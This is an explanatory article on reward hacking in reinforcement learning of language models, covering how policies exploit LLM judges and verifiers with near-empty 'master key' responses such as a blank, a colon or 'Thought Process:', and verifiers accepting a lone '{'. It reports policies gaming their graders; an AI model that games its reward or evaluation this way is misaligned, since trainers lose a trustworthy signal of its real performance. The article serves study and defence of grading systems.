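# How Language-Model Judges and Learned Verifiers Are Exploited as Reinforcement-Learning Rewards

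## How a model's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models apply this method after a model has learned to predict text and imitate worked examples. They use it to improve the model's mathematics or code, or to make it more helpful or more careful with dangerous requests. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model.

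A language model is a cheap grader and can assess kinds of answers that no program can check, but it also accepts some wrong answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it can make these wrong answers more likely too. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training reward rises while the quality of the outputs stalls or falls. To detect this, they need an outside evaluator (an answer key, a stronger model or a panel) that scores the model being trained but never supplies its reward.

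### The training loop

The language model being trained is usually called the policy, a term from general reinforcement learning for a rule that picks an action in each situation. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe the situation as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

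Each round of training has three steps. The policy writes several answers to each question in a batch, sampling tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. A grader gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. An optimization algorithm then changes the policy's weights slightly to make the token choices in the better-rewarded answers more probable and those in the others less probable. The next round starts from the changed policy.

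The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For each of 10,400 updates, the company sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That comes to more than five million graded answers, far too many for human graders.

The reward is the only information about quality that enters the update. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) points out that existing algorithms all fully "trust" the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. Its example is PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solution steps in which about 20% of the labels are wrong, even though trained annotators labelled the steps carefully.

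### Four kinds of grader

A rule-based checker is a program. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI required the policy to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that the checker could find it and compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker ran the policy's code against prepared test cases. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the typical rule, a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. Such a checker is fast and consistent, but it works only for questions whose answers a program can check.

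The remaining graders are judges, which are language models whose verdict or score on the policy's output serves as the reward. Some judges receive the question, a reference answer known to be correct and the policy's answer, and decide whether the two answers agree. This helps when a correct answer can take many forms that a program would struggle to match, such as a sentence of explanation instead of a number. DeepSeek-AI published a prompt for such a judge that asks for a written analysis of the answer and then a label of correct or incorrect. The company used these verdicts to select examples for a later round of supervised training, but the same prompt could produce rewards without any changes.

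A reference-free judge receives only the question and the policy's answer, so its verdict depends on what it can work out itself. Many such judges are reward models, which are language models with an added output that produces a single number, trained on pairs of answers, one of which is labelled better. DeepSeek-AI trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs labelled with an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. To guard against known biases, the company queried the labelling model four times per pair with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset.

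A rubric judge works from a list of weighted criteria written for one question. It marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In a hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer advises calling an ambulance and another that it asks how long the pain has lasted.

The term verifier applies across these types. It means any program or model used to decide whether an answer or solution step is correct, or whether a criterion is met.

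Trainers use judges because many of the qualities they want from a language model can't be checked automatically. Srivastava and Aggarwal give helpfulness and humor as examples. These are hard to define with a labelled dataset, but people can say which of two answers is more helpful or funnier, and a reward model can learn from those choices. Replacing human feedback with feedback from AI systems then saves most of the cost. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. It did use them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its final training stage, because it had found that more updates against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* lists as an open problem that rewards from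 a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and that a dependable alternative is hard to build for tasks like writing.

### From rewards to updates

How much a single wrong verdict matters depends on how the algorithm converts rewards into changes. Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI later used for R1. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

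advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

When each answer gets a single reward, every token in it receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the whole answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO also limits how far the policy moves by clipping large changes and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the policy. Neither limit depends on whether the answer was right.

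In an invented example, the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge mistakenly accepts one that is empty. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. (The variance is averaged over all eight answers, following the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven would change the results only a little.) The empty answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65. Each of the other seven gets about −0.38, including any that came close to a solution.

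If the judge had rejected all eight answers, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the question would have provided no learning signal. Because of one mistaken verdict, the question's entire signal favors an empty answer.

The rarer accepted answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each one receives. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − *s*)/*s*). This is 1 when half the group is accepted, 3.9 when one answer is accepted out of 16 (the group size for R1), and 7.9 when one is accepted out of 64 (the group size in *DeepSeekMath*). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A false positive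 (a wrong or worthless output that the judge accepts) therefore gets the largest advantage when it is the only accepted answer to a hard question.

### Why a good accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95% whatever mix of answers it sees. But the policy learns from the answers that receive a reward, and the share of those that are wrong depends heavily on how often the policy is right. The figures below illustrate this for 10,000 answers.

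| Questions the policy solves | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 60% | 5,700 | 200 | 3% |

Almost all the answers this judge rewards are correct when the policy solves 60% of its questions, but nearly a third are wrong when it solves only 10%. The judge is least useful on questions the policy mostly fails, which are often the ones trainers want to use reinforcement learning for. At this error rate, the case of the empty answer is not unusual. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would reward at least one of eight wrong answers about 34% of the time, and at least one of 16 about 56% of the time.

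The problem shown in the table shrinks as the policy improves from 10% to 60%, provided that the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted, stays at 5%. Training can raise that rate, because the 5% is an average over the wrong answers the policy wrote when the rate was measured. Suppose there were 1,000 such answers, 10 of them empty. The judge accepted all 10 empty answers and 40 of the other 990, which makes 50 in all, or 5%. If training then rewards empty answers until they make up half of the policy's wrong answers, the same judge will accept about 52% of wrong answers. To detect this risk from accuracy figures collected before training, someone would have had to break them down by answer type and look at the empty answers.

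### Early measurements

One early sign of this effect in language models came from an experiment that did not train a policy against its grader. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to write solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by whether its final number was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With 6-billion-parameter models, this method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without a verifier.

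The 6-billion-parameter system improved as it was given more candidate solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then got worse. A larger pool can only make a correct solution more likely to be present, so the decline had to come from how the verifier chose among them. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wide enough search finds solutions that fool the verifier, though they did not examine such solutions. Two other observations fit this explanation. A large solution-writer with a small verifier did much better than a small solution-writer with a large verifier, from which they inferred that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. Also, some solutions with flawed reasoning were labeled correct in the verifier's training data because the labels depended only on the final number.

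Arithmetic problems come with an answer key, which served as the outside evaluator. Most tasks that need a judge have no key, and asking people to score thousands of outputs at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy with a proxy's scores as its only reward, while the gold model scored the same outputs.

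They applied pressure to the proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning with PPO, and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the untrained policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far the policy had moved they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how differently two models distribute probability over possible answers. With *d* for the square root of that divergence and *R* for the gain in gold score over the initial policy, the results followed two curves:

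best-of-*n*: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much true improvement the pressure brings at first, and β how quickly that improvement erodes. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so the training reward alone would not have shown that true improvement had peaked.

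Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held at *n* = 60,000. They say the reinforcement-learning formula probably does not hold close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size, while α in the reinforcement-learning curve hardly changed. The formula therefore predicts a later and higher peak for a larger reward model, though there is still a peak as long as β is above zero.

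Policy size had little effect on how much the policy exploited the judge. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a better gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If a more capable policy were better at exploiting a given judge, its gap should have been wider. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two sizes. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could, so the result is weak evidence about today's policies.

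They also tried a common safeguard, penalizing divergence from the initial policy. In their setting, this had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score settled sooner, but at a given distance from the initial policy it was no higher than without the penalty. They thought this result might depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall. Under simple assumptions about its distribution, noise makes the true gain smaller than the proxy's score suggests, but the gain still goes up.

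The amount of training data for the proxy also matters, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their reward models were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the attainable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. In their simplified model, the data give no information about answers outside the comparisons, so optimization can at most find the best answer the data cover, and the best of M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the attainable gain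 by only about 40%. Moving the policy further than the data support brings no more true gain and risks a loss. The law fitted their measurements closely, but they optimized by best-of-*n* sampling and by reweighting the policy's outputs, so applying it to full reinforcement learning is an extrapolation.

A gold model is imperfect as an outside evaluator because it is also a model and can share the proxy's errors. If both overrate confident prose, both scores rise and the gold score doesn't reveal the hack. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. An answer key, where one exists, is better evidence than a gold model's score.

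Developers nevertheless tend to choose a judge by static evaluation. They collect a fixed set of outputs, usually from the policy before training or from similar models, label them using human raters or an answer key, and count how often the judge agrees with the labels. During training, though, the judge scores outputs from a policy that is learning to get high scores from it. Measuring how well agreement on the fixed set predicts agreement on these outputs takes a full training run against the judge, with an outside evaluator scoring the policy along the way.

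## Near-empty answers accepted by judges that hold the correct answer

A judge that is given the reference answer has an easier task than other model graders, since it only has to decide whether two answers agree. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that a strong model can fail even at this. They were training Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times larger. It was given the reference answers, and its YES or NO became the reward.

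During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:", and nearly all its other replies were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs, despite a prompt instruction to answer NO whenever a solution was unclear or incomplete.

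Phrases like these normally open a worked solution, so the policy probably found the exploit by sometimes stopping after the first line. Once the judge accepts such a phrase on 90% of questions, a real attempt earns more reward only if the policy can solve more than 90% of them. Judged by reward alone, the run would have looked very successful. The problem was visible in the length of the answers, and anyone who read a few could see that they contained no solution.

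### Ten responses and five question sets

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten near-empty responses they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openings "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The last three are words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten answers any question, so the share a judge accepts is its false-positive rate, and no one has to label the responses.

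They submitted each response as the answer to every question in five datasets. The multi-subject set has 6,000 factual and commonsense questions, and NaturalReasoning has 5,000 open-ended ones. The other three contain math problems: 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 5,000 high-school problems from MATH, and 933 problems from the American competition AIME. The general-purpose judges all used the same prompt, while the specialized verifiers (models fine-tuned to compare answers with a reference) used their own prompts.

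The table gives the false-positive rate, in percent, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B (Meta) | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B (Meta) | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
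| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| Omni-Judge (specialized) | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

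The last column matters more than the averages for a judge that will supply rewards, because one response that works is enough for a policy to exploit. General-Verifier's average on MATH is only 13.8% because it accepted seven of the ten responses on at most 3% of the problems, but it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems.

The paper's abstract is worded more generally than these results support. It describes near-empty responses that "consistently elicit false positive rewards" and names o1 and Claude 4 among the affected models. On the multi-subject set, those two judges accepted less than 1% of such responses on average, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted them more than fifty times as often. The wording fits the two judges better in mathematics, where o1 accepted an average of 17.6% on GSM8K, and Claude 4 accepted an average of 25.6% on MATH and 28.2% on AIME.

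The effect of these rates on training would depend on how good the policy already is. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 56% of the AIME problems, so a policy that solves fewer than that would get more reward by submitting blanks. The most successful response against o1 worked on only 3.4% of the multi-subject questions, so almost any policy would get more reward there by trying to answer. A policy could still learn to use the response only on questions it can't solve, but Zhao and colleagues did not train policies against these closed models.

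### Why a larger judge can do worse

Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty responses far more often than Qwen2.5-7B, with averages of 66.8% and 12.6% over the five sets. Zhao and colleagues also tested other sizes of the model. The acceptance rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was useless as a judge, however, because its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

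Anyone choosing between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models by static evaluation would probably have picked the larger one. It agreed better with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88 against 0.80, and scored 94% against 89% on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare answers with a reference. The evidence that larger judges accept more near-empty answers comes mostly from this one model family. LLaMA3-70B was modestly worse than LLaMA3-8B on four of the five sets and better on NaturalReasoning. The effect also doesn't extend to fluent wrong solutions, which fool larger judges less.

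Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that a larger model may solve the question itself and output YES because its own result matches the reference answer, so the policy's response plays no part in the verdict. They sometimes saw Claude 4 do this but rarely saw it in other models. On this account, the smallest model avoids the error because it compares little more than the surface of the two texts, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models accept anything loosely similar, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models can compare precisely without solving the problem themselves.

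If the hypothesis is right, a judge that is not given the question should make the error less often. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 51.4% to 4.9% on the multi-subject set. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on every set.

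On NaturalReasoning, though, the larger judge still accepted 50.1% of the near-empty responses, down from 62.3%. It can hardly have been solving questions it could not see, so the hypothesis leaves many of these errors unexplained. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question only for mathematics, because in other subjects a judge often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They measured false positives without the question but did not report how many correct answers the judge still accepted.

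A judge may also use the reference answer to fill in what the policy left out. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, where they used Qwen2.5-72B to grade students' short answers to science questions. In some of its errors, the judge ignored a response such as "solution" and reconstructed a correct justification from the reference.

These were exceptions, however. When Deng and colleagues replaced the students' answers with constant strings, including "Solution" and "I don't know", the judge rejected more than 90% of them. The same model had accepted "Solution" on 69% to 91% of questions in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, although it saw the question and the reference answer in both cases. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues' grading scheme had labels for irrelevant and off-topic answers, whereas the judge in the earlier test could reply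 only YES or NO. Nobody has varied the labels alone, so this is a guess, but the contrast does mean that a false-positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when a judge has less information. The researchers, at Huawei, trained a judge to score answers to questions about images. By default, the judge could not see the image. When its task was to extract a value from the policy's response, it could not see the correct value either, and a program then compared the two. The researchers tested the judge on 250 responses that contained reasoning but no final answer. These are a subtler case than a blank space because the correct answer could appear in the reasoning.

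The judge credited 11.5% of these responses, 14.1% when also given the image, and 15.7% when given the correct values. Both increases are in the direction expected if the judge solves the problem itself or copies from the reference, but they are small for a sample of 250. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% in all three conditions, so a test on ordinary responses alone would have missed any difference.

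Telling a judge not to solve the problem does not seem to be enough to prevent it from accepting near-empty answers. General-Verifier's standard prompt tells it to check only whether the answers are equivalent and not to solve the question. When Zhao and colleagues used that prompt, General-Verifier still accepted blank spaces as answers to two-thirds of the MATH problems.

They also had judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, then took the majority of five sampled verdicts. This can help judges that have no reference answer, but the results were mixed for these judges, which had one. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting near-empty answers fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject set but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. LLaMA3-8B improved on all five sets, most of all on AIME, where its rate fell from 82% to about 8%.

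Zhao and colleagues tested written reasoning and voting only in combination, so their results don't show which one caused the increases. Reasoning is the more likely cause because it gives a judge room to solve the problem, and a judge would succeed at this most often on grade-school arithmetic. Voting removes errors that differ from sample to sample, but a judge that solves the problem each time will tend to make the same error in all five samples.

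### Training a judge on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning. They started from 160,000 examples released by an earlier project, each with a question, a reference answer, a policy's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a step-by-step solution, then kept only the first sentence and labelled it NO. A typical example states only that the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations.

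They checked that the new examples included none of the ten test responses, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted on average 0.1% (7B) and 0.8% (32B) of the near-empty responses. The highest acceptance rate for any single response on any set was 2.9% for the 7B judge and 5.4% for the 32B judge.

A judge could reach such figures by rejecting nearly everything, so agreement on ordinary answers matters too. Five of the researchers labelled 500 answers by majority vote, without a language model's help. The 7-billion-parameter judge and GPT-4o each agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.90, and the 32-billion-parameter judge at 0.87.

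Ordinary training examples produced most of the improvement, and adding the truncated answers eliminated most of the remaining false acceptances. The earlier project had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 160,000 original examples alone. That judge accepted 1.1% of the near-empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the model before fine-tuning, and agreed with people at a kappa of 0.91. It did worse on NaturalReasoning, where it accepted the colon and the blank space on about 11% of questions each. Adding the truncated answers lowered the average acceptance rate on that set from 5.2% to 0.7%.

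The original examples helped a surprising amount, given that their labels came from the same model that had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run. Presumably few of the labelled answers were near-empty, so the new judge learned to compare answers while training on few examples of that model's mistake.

These are all static results on ten fixed responses, and judges can accept others too. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepts rewordings of the English phrases, one of them on half of the GSM8K problems. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found that a judge that resists the ten responses may still accept others, although the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge resisted them much better than most.

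### Newer judges and new training runs

Zhao and colleagues compared judges released in 2024 and 2025. Li and colleagues tried the same ten responses on later open models from the same developers and from Google, also released in those years. At least one of the ten was accepted on 83% of the MATH questions by Qwen3-30B, 68% by Llama-3.3-70B and 61% by Google's small Gemma 3 model. On GSM8K all three rates were above 90%. These figures count a question if any of the ten responses works, so they can't be compared with the averages in the table, but they show that the later open models still had the problem. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the closed models of 2026, and the rates for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 are weak evidence about their successors.

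Li and colleagues also checked whether policies still find such responses on their own. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using Qwen3-30B as the judge, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. Five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted, 88% were completely empty. In three further runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong outputs, below the threshold for collapse. The failure that Zhao and colleagues reported can therefore occur with a different judge, different data and a different training algorithm (they used REINFORCE, a simpler method), but most runs avoided it.

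Fine-tuning the judge helped in training as well as in static tests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, Qwen3-30B, on a mixture of acceptable answers and responses that should be rejected, then repeated the 20 training runs. None collapsed, and the number of empty outputs the judge wrongly accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. But the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs.

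In Li and colleagues' static test, General-Verifier almost always rejected the ten responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that it accepted blank spaces on most MATH problems. The two groups may have prompted the verifier or read its verdicts differently. But when Li and colleagues used it as the training judge, all five runs collapsed. The policy had learned to write solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier supplied the missing answer itself and approved it.

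## Mathematical answer checkers that test well and fail in training

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the answer key, but it sometimes rejects correct answers, an error called a false negative. Trainers therefore use language-model judges, even though these make the opposite error and sometimes approve an empty answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both errors on fixed sets of answers and then trained policies with each kind of verifier. One model they had fine-tuned to verify answers beat its untuned version on the fixed sets, but during training it rewarded a policy for writing a single bracket.

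### Correct answers that a program rejects

A rule-based checker converts the policy's final answer to a standard form before comparing it with the reference answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a problem gives sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10 for two acute angles and asks for β. The reference answer is π/4, and the policy answered 45°. These are the same angle, but they have no characters in common, so a text comparison rejects the answer. A checker that can do algebra also rejects it if it drops the degree sign, because it then compares 45 with about 0.785. It would need a rule for converting degrees to radians and a way to detect that the question asks for an angle.

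Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote to questions from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample (a kappa of 0.93). When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was almost always right, but the checkers also rejected some correct answers. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of the correct answers on average, and the other two, which can parse mathematical notation, accepted 92% and 93%. The paper's introduction gives the 86% figure for rule-based checkers in general. On general-science questions, the three accepted between 35% and 58% of the correct answers.

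Rule-based checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers when the policy was stronger. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, one of the better checkers, accepted 92% of correct answers from two reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger policies solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and harder for rules to match.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another common checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models re-marked them and agreed that 38.5% were correct. (This is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the policy's answers.) The researchers read 200 of the answers that the models had marked correct and found one mistake. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was a difference in wording, as when the policy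 wrote "odd" and the reference said "any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting came next, then differences in notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5).

A checker's accuracy also depends on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The audit also found a configuration that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so rule-based checkers can produce false positives too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

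In GRPO, a false negative removes or reverses part of the learning signal. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If two answers are correct, one written as π/4 and the other as 45°, and the checker accepts only π/4, then 45° gets the same negative advantage as the six wrong answers. The policy then learns to write radians, which does little harm.

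The first case is more harmful, and Xu and colleagues found it often. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked no answer correct for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models. Xu and colleagues also report that the share of questions with at least one wrongful rejection rose to about half by the end of training. That share is cumulative and could not have fallen, so the rise doesn't show that the checker was getting worse.

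### Better scores in the static test

Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck only the answers that Math-Verify rejected, to recover the correct ones. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an untuned reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned it as a verifier. For 1,000 training questions, they had it judge answers written by the 32-billion-parameter model, kept the judgments that matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of those judgments.

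They compared both versions with two verifiers that other groups had fine-tuned. General-Verifier, which was also tested on near-empty answers, writes out its reasoning before its verdict, as the DeepSeek model does, while xVerify gives only a verdict.

All figures in the table are percentages. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Both cover only answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, which makes the test hard. The fourth column comes from a separate test, in which Huang and colleagues submitted 13 types of worthless answer to 471 problems, including lone symbols, random characters and statements that the answer is correct.

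| Model behind the program | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, untuned | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | Stayed close |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | Parted after about 450 rounds |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | Stayed close |
| xVerify, 3B | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | Stayed close |

Fine-tuning clearly worked by the measures in the first two columns. Across all answers to questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, the program alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers. With the fine-tuned model as a backup, it accepted 97.3%, and 98.3% of the answers it accepted were correct.

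Public tests of verifiers also use a fixed collection of answers. *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, covers numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and strings, and has a harder companion set. Qwen2.5-72B did well on VerifyBench despite accepting most near-empty answers.

### Training against the fine-tuned verifier

Huang and colleagues then used each combination of program and model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 questions per round. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o, as an outside evaluator, scored the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions.

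With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and GPT-4o's score agreed for about 450 rounds. The training reward then jumped, while GPT-4o's score fell steeply toward the end of the run and accuracy on mathematical benchmarks collapsed. Most of the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters.

The verifier's written reasoning shows how this happened. One problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The verifier misread this as {0.3}, a set containing only 0.3, treated the set as equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer. On a harder problem where the answer was random characters, the verifier copied them, broke off its reasoning, and marked the answer as equivalent to the reference.

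The program that ran before the model gave no protection. Even if it rejected "{" every time, the answer still went on to the model. An answer earns the reward if either verifier accepts it, so worthless answers succeed at least as often as they would against the model alone.

At its best checkpoint, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone, 57.3% for the untuned model and 57.0% for General-Verifier. The best checkpoint's score doesn't reflect the later collapse, and the damage is clearer on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematical problems, the rewards diverged at about round 400, and the policy reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the program alone and 60.6% for General-Verifier. On general-science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 rounds. That policy scored 35.9% on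 GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with the program alone raised the score to 41.4%, and training with General-Verifier raised it to 45.0%.

### What fine-tuning changed

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that model-based verifiers are open to hacking "particularly after fine-tuning". Their evidence for the effect of fine-tuning comes from the one verifier they fine-tuned themselves. General-Verifier and xVerify are also fine-tuned, and neither led to hacking in these runs.

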